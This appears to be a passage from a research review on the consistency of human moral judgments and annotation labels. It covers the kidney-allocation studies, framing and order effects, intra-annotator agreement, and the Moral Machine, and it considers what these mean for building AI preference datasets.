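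Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of real change. The models of two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which randomness that is equally strong in every session would not cause. But the correlation was only −.12, so the time between sessions explains very little of the disagreement.

They then divided participants at the median for each kind of stability, which gives four groups.

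| Repeated answers | Session models | People | What characterized their choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Simplified in a similar way, from a more complex start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and the weights shifted between sessions |

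Each measure is split at its median, so about half of the participants will count as unstable on it, however steady the group is as a whole. Keswani and colleagues define model stability as a sum over pairs of consecutive sessions, so someone who completed five sessions has four terms and someone who completed three has two. Unless the researchers corrected for this, people with fewer sessions were more likely to be placed in an unstable group.

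The shifting weights in the last group also need careful interpretation. Keswani and colleagues found that the total shift grew from session to session, with a correlation of .74, but they measured it by adding up squared changes, which are never negative, so the total can never fall. The more important finding is that this group shifted more than the others. Random answers could produce that too, because they would make the estimated weights jump around even if the person's values stayed the same.

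Stable answers may not be especially authentic. At the end of the last session, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them. These scores seemed to match actual choices less well in the two groups with stable answers, whose members said they had considered more features than they appeared to use. The evidence is borderline (p = .05) and comes only from people who completed all five sessions. Still, a person can become consistent by relying on one or two features while believing that several others matter.

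### What unstable answers do to a trained model

Keswani and colleagues trained three kinds of models to predict people's choices. Two were small neural networks trained separately for each participant. The third was GPT-2, an early language model, which they trained on half of everyone's answers pooled together.

All three models made more errors on participants who were unstable on both measures than on those who were stable on both. The difference in error rate was 16 percentage points for the individual networks based on the Bradley-Terry model, and the other individual networks showed a similar pattern. For the pooled model, the difference was 5 points. The pooled model could not learn each person's own priorities, so it did worse than the individual networks for every group and had less of an advantage to lose on the unstable participants. Its smaller difference therefore doesn't mean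 that pooling protects against instability.

The models may have learned what the unstable participants wanted better than their scores suggest, because the researchers scored each prediction against a single answer, which may have been a departure from the person's usual choice. If someone departs from her usual choices 15% of the time, a model that has learned those choices perfectly will still disagree with 15% of her answers. Some of the 16 points must come from this, perhaps most of them. One could find out how many by also repeating the test items several times and scoring the model against each person's most frequent answer.

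Errors that increase over time are harder to dismiss as noise. For participants who were unstable on both measures, models trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors as the number of choices between the training and test data grew. For the second session, the trend was not quite significant. The increase was small. For models trained on the first session, the error rate rose by less than one percentage point each time the number of intervening choices doubled.

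Sheraz and colleagues tested whether a model trained on everyone's answers improved when each person's stability was added to its inputs. They tried three types of models on two datasets. Accuracy rose slightly in four of the six cases and fell in two, with changes between −0.7 and +0.2 percentage points. They did not remove the unstable answers, so these results provide little evidence about whether filtering them would help.

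### Which answer should a system follow?

Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should respond to a change in someone's preferences by following the earlier preference, the later one, a combination of the two, or neither. They think the answer depends on why the preference changed, which their own data show is hard to find out.

The participants with stable answers came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have grown tired and stopped reading everything, in which case the system should follow their earlier choices. Or they may have started without a settled view and worked out what mattered to them by making choices, in which case it should follow the later ones. Both explanations predict the same sequence of choices, so more data of the same kind would not show which is right.

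The participants who kept using many features are just as hard to interpret. They may not have formed their preferences yet, in which case a developer should keep asking. Or they may think that a decision about someone's life deserves attention to every detail. In that case, Keswani and colleagues suggest that a system could follow the participants' current preferences and point out the inconsistencies to them.

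Developers still have to decide whether people are learning before choosing a technical method. Some existing methods give more weight to recent choices, which makes sense if people are learning. Others are designed to be robust to random errors, which makes sense if people aren't.

Interviews can provide some of the missing reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 4 of the 20 participants changed their opinion of a feature, and 6 expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence. These counts don't show how often people change their minds in a survey where nobody asks for reasons.

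The interviews also suggest that missing information could make answers inconsistent, even without noise or a change of values. Some participants wanted to know more about the patients and said it might change their decision. Two thought child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young, but the descriptions didn't give the children's ages. A participant who imagines toddlers in one session and teenagers in the next could choose different patients while applying the same principle. The inconsistency would then come from the item, and a filter that drops the annotator would leave that item in the dataset.

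Other participants settled hard cases with a tie-breaker. One felt the pros and cons cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longest. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that forced choices hide two states. A person may be indifferent because nothing important separates the options, or conflicted because strong considerations favor each one. Either way, she has to choose, and the dataset records her choice as a preference.

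They also describe a reasonable kind of inconsistency. Some people care about the overall pattern of decisions, for example that no group should lose out too often. Someone who has just given ten kidneys in a row to parents might choose a childless patient next, even though she chose the parent when the same pair appeared earlier. Her two answers conflict, but she may be following a consistent policy.

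Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when people resolve indecision in different ways and a model treats their answers as ordinary preferences. Some simulated people tossed a coin, others followed their most important priority that favored one of the options, and others chose the option most similar to themselves. On average, the learned rules were nearly as good as the true ones, losing 0.5%, 1.1% and 2.6% respectively of the typical range between the best and worst choices. In the worst cases, the losses were 21%, 17% and 39% of the maximum range.

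The simulated people who favored options similar to themselves did the most damage, although they broke every tie the same way each time. A repeat check would have missed this bias but caught the people who broke ties by coin toss. Their coin tosses added noise but did not bias the learned weights.

Flanigan and Si propose letting people say they are undecided, which in their simulations could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn someone's priorities. They also cite an earlier kidney experiment in which participants often used such an option when they had it. According to Sheraz and colleagues, the prototype of the Duke survey had a "Flip a coin" button, but the study did not use it, so participants who thought both patients had an equal claim to the kidney still had to pick one.

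## The same moral case judged in different wordings

The kidney studies shuffled the layout of each repeated pair but always stated the facts in the same words. Research on rewording mostly follows a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people and participants choose between two programs. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, reproduce both versions:

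| Wording | Safe program | Risky program | Chose the safe program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, the other 400 die, so the two versions seem to describe the same outcomes. Psychologists call the difference in answers a valence framing effect, because one version presents the outcomes positively and the other negatively.

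As with the two layouts of the kidney pair, the gap between separate groups does not show how many people would change their answer. The share could be 50%, if everyone who changed moved from the safe program to the risky one. It could be as high as 94%, if 72% moved that way, 22% moved the other way and only 6% chose the risky program both times. Because changes in opposite directions cancel out, the two groups would give identical results if 30% moved each way, and the item would appear unaffected by rewording.

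McDonald and colleagues criticize an earlier meta-analysis for treating the difference between groups as the share of judgments that framing changes. The meta-analysis concluded that about 80% of judgments don't change, but a 20-point gap between groups means only that at most 80% stay the same.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore tested four types of moral framing effect within subjects, so they could compare each person's answers with one another. McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles with within-subject designs and 86 that compared groups, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong overstate when they describe all earlier work on moral framing as comparing separate groups. They conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments, though an effect on certain cases doesn't make people's verdicts on every case suspect.

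A person who sees both wordings might change her answer even if the rewording has no effect on her. In the weekly dilemma study, people switched sides 14% of the time although only the characters' names changed. Suppose that 20% of annotators give different answers to two paraphrases, and that 14% would have contradicted themselves on an identical repeat. By the formula given earlier, the rewording would have changed the usual answer of only about 8% of annotators. Nearly two thirds of those who failed the check would have failed it through ordinary wavering.

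To separate the effect of wording from random wavering, a researcher needs a control group that sees the same wording twice after the same interval. The other participants see both wordings, and half should see each one first, because the first may affect how they read the second. Comparisons between separate groups have an advantage, because random wavering alone does not create a gap between them.

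### How large the effects usually are

McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. They measured each effect as Cohen's d, which for separate groups is the difference between the two average answers divided by the standard deviation. The average effect was 0.50, which by a standard conversion is like 61% of people choosing an option under one wording and 39% under the other. The original disease result is about 1.2, more than twice the average.

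Small studies tended to report larger effects, and many results were right at the threshold of statistical significance. Both patterns suggest that researchers or journals held back weaker findings. McDonald and colleagues added 93 estimated missing results and got an average effect of 0.22, or roughly 55% against 45%. This is a rough estimate because the correction assumes that small studies showed larger effects because weaker results went unpublished.

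Within-subject experiments had an average of 0.67. That figure is a different quantity, the average change divided by the standard deviation of people's individual changes, so it doesn't show that framing is stronger when people see both versions. If those changes were normally distributed, 0.67 would mean that about three quarters of people moved in the usual direction and a quarter in the opposite one. Some of the people in that quarter would again be wavering.

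The average also depends heavily on one story, the disease problem. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues classified by scenario, 116 came from the original problem and 91 from modified versions. Effects from the original averaged 0.55, and all the others averaged 0.46. Since the modified versions averaged 0.53, the remaining 36 effects must have averaged only about 0.3, even before any correction for missing studies. This estimate is approximate because it weights every effect equally. For a dataset of varied moral cases, 0.3 is probably a better guide than 0.50.

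The disease problem may also not measure moral judgment at all. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a literature review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, leaves it out because strange answers to it probably come from people not working out the consequences. McDonald and colleagues excluded studies that asked for preferences instead of moral judgments, yet the disease problem asks which program people would favor. If both programs are morally acceptable, someone can choose the safe one first and the risky one later without making a moral mistake. This also applies to any dataset in which annotators choose between two options.

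The evidence is less consistent for trolley problems, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Some participants read which people would die under each choice, and others read which would be saved. The Forum review reports that this change had quite large effects in two samples, of 361 and 60 people. But Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, concluded that such effects were not always large and did not always appear.

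### The question and the cases before it

A researcher can also keep the story the same and reword the question. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, gave 740 people in the United States 15 short stories about questionable behavior. Each participant rated on a nine-point scale how much they agreed that the acts were "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". For half the participants, "morally" came before the adjective.

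The average rating was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Adding "morally" made people slightly more accepting, mainly of disgusting acts, whose average rating fell from 4.09 to 3.37. The choice of words had no detectable effect on judgments of stories about deceit, harm compared with offense, or moral luck (where identical conduct has different results by chance).

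O'Hara and colleagues conclude that researchers can legitimately compare studies with different wordings. For the victimless and disgusting acts, the wording never moved the average rating across the midpoint, so they infer that it changed how strongly people judged the acts but not the verdict. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because many individuals can cross the midpoint while the average stays on one side. Average ratings of victimless acts, such as incest, ranged from 5.60 for "blameworthy" to 6.31 for "inappropriate". People's ratings varied so widely that a shift of that size could easily move one person in ten across the midpoint and change their yes/no label.

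Such a change wouldn't necessarily be inconsistent either. An act can be wrong without being blameworthy, for example if the person had a good excuse. *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* gives a similar reason for asking which option is "morally better": words such as "permissible" may make people think about laws and conventions.

The order of the stories had a larger effect. Participants judged three versions of the trolley problem. In "sidetrack", someone diverts the train onto a track where it kills one person. In "loop", the side track leads back to the five, but the person on it stops the train. In "footbridge", someone pushes a man in front of the train. Loop always came second, and the other two swapped places. These are the simple averages across all eight forms of the question, with higher numbers meaning less acceptable:

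| Case | Sidetrack came first | Footbridge came first |
|---|---|---|
| Sidetrack | 3.07 | 4.09 |
| Loop | 2.95 | 4.85 |
| Footbridge | 5.12 | 5.54 |

Ratings of the loop case moved by almost two points, depending on which case people had just read. People rated sidetrack a full point less acceptable after footbridge, but footbridge only 0.4 points more acceptable after sidetrack. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) argue in *Order effects in moral judgment* that earlier experiments also show a systematic pattern. In this pattern, according to the Forum review, an earlier case can make people stricter about the next one, but rarely more lenient. The review also reports that some cases get the same answers in any order, and that order affects marginal cases more.

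Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that people with high academic expertise on the issues in question were as susceptible to order and framing effects as others. So hiring moral philosophers as annotators would probably not remove these effects.

But an order effect may not be a mistake. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may notice for the first time that diverting the train also kills a person. If so, she has learned something, and she should apply it the next time she considers sidetrack. Researchers could test this by asking about the first case again at the end. If people are learning, the two groups should then give similar answers, because everyone will have considered all the cases.

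The usual remedy for a dataset is to counterbalance by giving each annotator the items in a different random order. But each label still depends partly on what the annotator had just read, and if only one person judges each item, this effect can't be averaged out. The dataset should therefore record the order in which each annotator saw the items, so that later users can at least look for the effect.

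### Asking again, separately or side by side

The earlier evidence that second answers can be more consistent than first ones came from *Fallible but improvable*, presented at a 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. A pilot with 148 people and an exploratory study with 451 preceded the main experiment with 1,313. One group judged the cases again separately, and another judged them again together. A third group saw the cases together with their own first answers and had to assess whether those answers were consistent.

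Participants rated each case on a six-point scale, so their two ratings for a pair could differ by 0 to 5 points. Adding up the differences for all five pairs gives an inconsistency score from 0 to 25. Someone whose ratings differed by 3, 0, 1, 0 and 2 points would score 6.

The main results, 0.231 for separate evaluation and 0.380 for joint evaluation, are averages of each participant's proportional reduction, not points on this scale. A fall from 10 to 5 is a reduction of 0.5, and so is a fall from 2 to 1. This is why the results differ slightly from the falls in the group averages given earlier, about 28% and 42%.

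| Second round | Separately | Together | Together, after assessing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average proportional reduction | 0.231 | 0.380 | 0.48 |
| Inconsistent pairs that became fully consistent | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Inconsistent pairs with the same difference as before | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Inconsistent pairs that became more inconsistent | 7% | 7% | 5% |

The advantage of joint over separate evaluation was statistically significant, but the further gain from the consistency question was not. People who openly admitted that their answers conflicted were more likely to change them, but some did not, and others reduced an inconsistency without recognizing it.

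*Fallible but improvable* counts any difference as inconsistent, even one between 5 and 6. In the first round, the average difference in an inconsistent pair was about 1.7 points, so many of these pairs would have received the same yes/no label. The shares of resolved pairs somewhat overstate the improvement, because they cover only pairs that were inconsistent the first time, and random changes alone would make some of those match. This affected all three groups, though, so it can't easily explain why joint evaluation did better than separate evaluation.

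It is better to collect separate answers to each paraphrase first, then show annotators both versions together and let them revise. If an annotator sees the paraphrases side by side from the start, the second label is no longer an independent measurement. She can recognize the case and copy her first rating, so perfect agreement might show only that she noticed the paraphrase. With two rounds, the first measures stability and the second lets annotators correct themselves, provided that the dataset keeps both sets of answers.

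Showing two cases together can also create a new judgment instead of correcting an old one. In *Moral preference reversals*, people who judged acts separately rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one person indirectly to save a few. When they saw the two acts together, the ranking reversed. Perhaps the numbers count for more because they are easier to compare side by side. This may not make the joint judgment more accurate, since it might just give too much weight to whatever is easiest to compare.

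Another option is to have annotators review each other's answers. In two experiments with 814 and 1,623 participants, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found that people were better at spotting inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than in their own (*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*). Participants also spent more time on other people's answers, but this explained only a fraction of the difference. A reviewer could point out a conflict and let the original annotator decide whether and how to resolve it.

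### When a rewording changes the case

Small changes can easily turn a paraphrase into a morally different case:

| First version | Second version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse gave the patient the wrong dose. | The patient received the wrong dose. | Responsibility: the nurse has disappeared |
| Tom tripped and broke the vase. | Tom broke the vase. | Intention: Tom may have done it on purpose |
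| The operation will save her. | The operation should save her. | Certainty: she may die anyway |

An annotator who blames Tom only in the second version isn't inconsistent. A filter that dropped her answers would lose the judgments of someone who had read both sentences carefully.

Even the classic wordings give readers different information. "200 people will be saved" leaves readers to infer what happens to the other 400, and someone who thinks a few more might survive has a reason to prefer that program to one under which "400 people will die". In the trolley case, participants read either that throwing the switch kills one person (the "death" wording) or that it saves five (the "saved" wording). Critics of framing research have long made this kind of objection. McDonald and colleagues reply that critics would have to apply it case by case, and that framing effects still show unreliability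 wherever the frames are equivalent.

Their test of equivalence required both versions to have the same expected value. This is necessary but not sufficient. In the disease problem, the safe and risky programs both save 200 people on average, but they are different options.

A more direct check is to state both how many people live and how many die. If the framing effect then disappears, the original wordings were probably giving people different information. The Forum review cites research in which framing effects disappeared when the problems were described more fully.

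But a fuller description can introduce new differences. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes a trolley experiment in which people chose between sacrificing one workman to save five and sacrificing five workmen to save one. This wording gives both consequences, but it also presents letting the five die as sacrificing them to save one. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die has a reason to answer this version differently from the usual one.

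Researchers can also ask participants what they took a scenario to mean. *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* followed each of its 18 dilemmas with four questions about probability. If people assume different chances of survival under two wordings, the wordings aren't equivalent for them. The Forum review mentions another study in which apparently equivalent wordings changed people's estimates of probability. Questions about probability should come after the moral judgment, because asking them first could change how people think about the case.

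Someone who did not write the paraphrases should also compare them for differences in who acts, what that person intends and how certain the outcome is. This applies both to the paraphrase pairs in the PluriHarms dataset and to reworded test questions for AI models. Disagreement among reviewers about whether a pair is equivalent is a good reason not to use it as a filter, though reviewers who agree may all have missed the same difference. Annotators can also help identify differences. In the ESPP experiment, people who saw both cases together left a quarter of their inconsistent pairs unchanged. Some may not have cared, while others may have seen a difference between cases that the researchers considered equivalent. Asking them why would help distinguish these reasons.

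Researchers can sometimes rule out noise from the answers alone. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, 1,745 people judged 21 versions of a war dilemma twice, with a change in whether the civilians or the soldiers were willing. Each version specified how many civilians would have to die to save a given number of soldiers. The researchers predicted that people who answered differently in the two conditions would still be consistent within each one. For example, someone who would sacrifice a million civilians to save two million soldiers should also do so to save seven million.

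If a person's answers form a coherent pattern under each wording but the two patterns differ, random wavering is an unlikely explanation. But this coherence doesn't show that the difference between the wordings is morally relevant. Willingness is plausibly relevant, but someone could respond just as coherently to a change from "saved" to "die". The dataset builder has to use their own moral judgment to decide which changes should count.

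## Text labelled again by the same people after two weeks

Much of the data that AI developers use consists of short texts with labels such as "offensive" or "not offensive". Repeat checks are simple here, because the researcher can show exactly the same text again and doesn't need a paraphrase that might change the case. Abercrombie and colleagues did this with four tasks:

- Offensive language: is the text offensive?
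- Sentiment: is it positive, negative or objective?
- Entailment: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither?
- Anaphora: does a word refer to something? The "it" in "I dropped it" does, but the "it" in "it is raining" doesn't.

The annotators were native English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific. They labelled 50 items in each of four tasks and the same items again two weeks later. Only the offensive language task is close to moral judgment. Thirty people began, and 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks.

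| Task | Self-agreement | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Anaphora | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Overall | 74.2% | 66.7% |

In the offensive language task, two different people gave different labels 31.7% of the time, and the same person gave different labels 25.6% of the time. The gap is only about 6 percentage points, so much of the disagreement between people may have come from individuals labelling inconsistently rather than from different standards of offensiveness.

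The annotators were about equally inconsistent. Their self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Even if everyone were equally consistent, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points over 200 items. A filter that dropped the least consistent annotators would therefore have removed some people whose low scores were due to chance.

### Why the choice of items matters

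Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which the original annotators of each dataset had disagreed. These are likely to include many borderline cases, so self-agreement on the whole dataset is probably higher. If 10% of a dataset consisted of disputed texts with self-agreement of 74%, and self-agreement on the rest were 97%, the figure for the whole dataset would be about 95%.

In *ToxiFrench* (2025), a dataset of French comments, the main annotator labelled 500 comments again and matched 97–98% of the earlier labels. But this was one person who knew the project well, so the result differs from lower figures elsewhere in more than the choice of items.

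Choosing disputed items can distort a repeat check in another way. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators rated the subjectivity of 1,000 texts from 0 to 100. The researchers then picked the 220 texts on which one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two, and added 30 less controversial texts. Two of the annotators rated all 250 again after four months.

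In the first round, correlations between annotators on these 250 texts ranged from −0.24 to 0.15. In the second round, the two annotators who returned had a correlation of 0.68, close to the 0.63 they had reached on all 1,000 texts in the first. They may have come to understand the task better, but agreement should have risen even without learning, because the researchers had picked the texts on which the first scores happened to be furthest apart. The same selection makes each annotator look less stable, since an unusually extreme first score will probably be followed by a more ordinary one.

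Abercrombie and colleagues avoided this problem by using other people's labels to choose the items and then collecting two new rounds. Their 74.4% is a reasonable estimate for disputed texts, but not for a whole dataset.

### Hate speech in two languages

Still, self-agreement can be just as low on texts that nobody picked for being controversial. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked native German speakers who were fluent in English to label 96 texts as hateful or not, then label the same texts again two to eight weeks later. Among the 22 people who finished and passed every attention check, average self-agreement was 74.5%.

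This is almost the same percentage as for offensive language, but kappa was 0.49 for hate speech and 0.27 for offensive language. The offensive language labels were probably more lopsided, so more of them matched by chance.

Individual self-agreement ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. The person with the lowest figure more likely confused the two labels in one of the rounds than guessed, because guessing would usually produce a figure near 50%. However, this person passed the attention checks in both rounds. Without this person, the average would be about 77%.

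The researchers also tested whether language affects the stability of labels. Earlier studies had found that people judge moral dilemmas differently in a second language and that swearwords feel weaker in it. Each participant therefore saw half the texts in the same language both times and the other half once in English and once in German. The same-language texts provide the control that paraphrase checks need.

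Participants repeated their earlier label 72.3% of the time when the language stayed the same and 76.9% of the time when it changed. The researchers had expected more agreement in the same language, a pattern that only eight of the 22 participants showed. They suspect that 96 texts were too few to separate the effect of language from other influences. Without the same-language control, one could easily have blamed translation for the 23% of labels that changed across languages.

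Combining many people's answers made the labels more stable. With 22 people voting, the majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of the 96 texts but still changed for about 11 of them in the second round. Most datasets have far fewer annotators per item, so their majority labels are probably less stable.

### How often researchers check

Abercrombie and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, in September 2022 to find out how common repeat checks are. Of more than 80,000 papers, they found 56 that reported self-agreement. Over half of these were about machine translation, mostly people's ratings of translation quality, and only one was about abusive language. None of the 56 papers suggested that an annotator's inconsistency might be informative rather than just a sign of poor quality.

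The 0.07% share exaggerates the neglect, because many papers in the archive don't involve human labels. But papers with human labels routinely report agreement between annotators, so researchers evidently know how to measure consistency.

For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses again after a delay, with the two responses in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, which the researchers describe as high stability. However, if a quarter of the ratings moved by one point and the rest stayed the same, the average change would be 0.25 points. Exact self-agreement would then be 75%, about the same as in the studies that found annotators inconsistent.

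*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that measures how often each annotator agrees with themselves and with others, then combines the two into a reliability score using weights the user chooses. This score can penalize people with unusual but settled views. In a simple average, someone who agrees with herself 95% of the time and with others 50% of the time scores 72.5%. Someone at 75% on both measures scores 75%, although her own labels are much less consistent.

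### How long to wait

If the second labelling comes too soon, annotators may repeat what they remember. If they copy 40% of their answers from memory and judge the rest afresh with 75% self-agreement, the measured self-agreement will be 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 85%. Despite this risk, most of the papers in the review that gave enough information repeated the items in the same session. Fifteen of the 56 did not make the interval clear, and the longest interval was a year.

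Two of the 56 papers studied the effect of time directly:

- Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had people rate 180 words and phrases twice on a nine-point scale from negative to positive, a few minutes to a few days apart. People changed 37% of their ratings, by 1.27 points on average, and changes became more common as the interval grew.
- Li, Ge and colleagues (2010), in *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, had annotators match the words of Chinese sentences with those of their English translations. Self-agreement was 98.2% after one week, 97.1% after two weeks and 94.5% after a month.

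Partly because of these results, Abercrombie and colleagues chose two weeks. The evidence for this interval is thin, especially for moral judgments, which are very different from matching words across languages. It is also unclear why agreement falls. If it falls only because people forget their earlier answers, it should stop falling once they have forgotten them, but if their standards change, it should keep falling. In the hate speech study, self-agreement did not fall further between two and eight weeks, which fits forgetting, but there were few data points. In the word-matching study, it was still falling between two weeks and a month.

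Annotators can remember a text as long as they forget how they labelled it. After four months, the Estonian annotators recognized some texts, including a news story about a house fire, but did not remember their scores. A yes/no verdict on a striking moral dilemma is probably easier to remember than a number between 0 and 100, so two weeks may be too short for such dilemmas.

But more participants usually drop out during a longer wait. If the people who return are more conscientious than those who leave, the study will overestimate self-agreement. This could affect the experiment with four tasks, which lost 14 of its 30 annotators, though some may have left because of the amount of work.

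### Sorting subjective items from ambiguous ones

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that self-agreement would also show why annotators disagree. They proposed a two-by-two grid with agreement between annotators, which they call reliability, on one axis and self-agreement, which they call stability, on the other. In the invented examples that follow, one for each cell, ten people decide twice whether a comment is offensive. Agreement between annotators is the share of the 45 possible pairs who gave the same label in the same round.

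| Comment | Labels | Self-agreement | Agreement between annotators | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threat to kill someone because of their religion | All ten call it offensive both times | 100% | 100% | Straightforward |
| A joke about priests | The same five call it offensive both times | 100% | 44% | Subjective |
| "Oh, that's just perfect", without context | Five call it offensive each time, but four people change their answer | 60% | 44% | Ambiguous or difficult |
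| A phrase that becomes a slur between the two rounds | Nobody calls it offensive at first, then nine do | 10% | 100%, then 80% | Shared change or systematic error |

The combination in the last row should be rare. If nearly everyone gives the same label in each round, individuals can be inconsistent only if the group changes its mind. The researchers suggest this might happen over longer periods, for example after #MeToo or Black Lives Matter.

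In the experiment, 40% of the items fell into the grid's straightforward cell, 36.5% into the ambiguous one, 14.5% into the subjective one and 9% into the last. To test these interpretations, two postdoctoral researchers labelled the items as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous. They often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. After they settled their differences with a third researcher, their labels had no significant relationship with the two kinds of agreement (p = 0.26), so the test did not support the grid.

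The test was weak because the experts' labels were a poor standard. Each item's position in the grid was also uncertain, because with only 16 annotators, an item's self-agreement has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. In the offensive language task, chance would account for roughly half the variation between items, so many items were probably in the wrong cell.

But a larger study might not fix the grid, because ambiguity doesn't always make people inconsistent. One annotator may always read "Oh, that's just perfect" as sarcastic while another always takes it literally. The comment will then look subjective, even though they would agree if they knew the context. Conversely, an annotator can understand a joke and still change her label because the joke is at the limit of what she finds acceptable, just as people changed their answers on close calls between kidney patients.

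In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose separating four influences on labels: stable differences in interpretation, the ambiguity of the item, an annotator's general tendencies, and momentary slips. They applied this to the data from *VariErr NLI* (2024), in which four annotators labelled 500 entailment items and explained each label. Two months later, the same annotators judged whether the explanations, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written them.

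The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. Some of this difference is circular, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. Yet annotators were less likely to reject their own explanations on these items. They could apparently defend their reading even when others disagreed.

Asking annotators for reasons gives information that a second label can't. But an annotator can find the explanations for two different labels reasonable, so accepting an earlier explanation is easier than giving the same label again. Four annotators are also too few to show how common any of these patterns are.

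### When a changed label is an improvement

Annotators may also change their labels because they have become better at the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied 25 people who looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. The annotators included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

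On average, annotators kept 65% of their technique labels. Some of the changes had a clear direction, whereas random slips between two similar labels should be about equally common in both directions. Annotators used the broad label "Liking" 25% less and the more specific "Labeling" 46% more, and the most common substitution was from "Liking" to "Labeling". They also worked faster and became more certain of their answers.

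The annotators whom the researchers counted as experts, psychologists and communication specialists, were more consistent than the others. They also showed more signs of improvement, such as noticing more intentions and consequences. So learning doesn't necessarily make an annotator look unstable, but Markiewicz and colleagues point out that perfect consistency would leave no room for learning.

Language models also did slightly better with the later labels. When a model received 30 labelled dialogues as examples, the overlap between its answers and the annotators' labels on other dialogues rose from 0.521 with the earlier labels to 0.536 with the later ones. This is weak evidence of learning, because the researchers held a session to clear up misunderstandings after the first 30 dialogues, and the test labels came from after that session. The later examples may have worked better simply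 because they followed the same conventions as the test labels. Agreement between annotators barely rose, from 0.319 to 0.327 on Krippendorff's alpha, so the annotators did not clearly move towards a common standard.

Annotators who know the labels well can still change their answers. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story, using labels the expert had devised. The expert did this three times per myth, five weeks to ten months apart. The segment boundaries were fairly stable, but the kappas for the labels were only 0.17 to 0.29. In many of the changes, the same label began one segment earlier or later. The study had only one annotator, but it shows that a low kappa can come from an orderly change rather than careless answers.

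Sometimes a changed label clearly corrects a mistake. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), people who reviewed their own earlier assessments of translations mainly marked errors they had missed the first time. But they could see those assessments, so this was not an independent repeat.

Improvement in moral labels is hard to recognize. Someone who has read hundreds of hateful comments may call fewer of them hateful because she now understands the definition better, or because she has become used to them. Either would shift her labels steadily in the same direction. A researcher could show annotators their earlier and later labels in random order, without saying which is which, and ask them to choose one and explain why. An annotator who has learned something should be able to point to what she missed the first time.

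## The Moral Machine and the correction of inconsistent survey choices

The Moral Machine website collected 39.6 million moral choices from 2.3 million people between 2016 and 2017. Its users saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups would die. Comparing a person's earlier and later answers requires them to judge the same item twice, but the site had no planned repeats. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) relied instead on varying the order of the scenarios and the position of the outcomes.

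### How a session worked

Each session had 13 scenarios. Twelve covered six contrasts, two scenarios each: women versus men, younger versus older people, fitter versus less fit people, higher versus lower social status, humans versus pets, and larger versus smaller groups. The thirteenth combined characters at random. The website also varied whether the groups were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

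Three kinds of variation protected the averages from bias:

- The order of the scenarios changed between sessions, so tiredness towards the end did not affect one contrast more than another.
- The two outcomes switched sides at random, so a habit of clicking on the left did not favor any group.
- Either group could be the one that died if the car stayed on course, so a reluctance to swerve did not count for or against women, for example.

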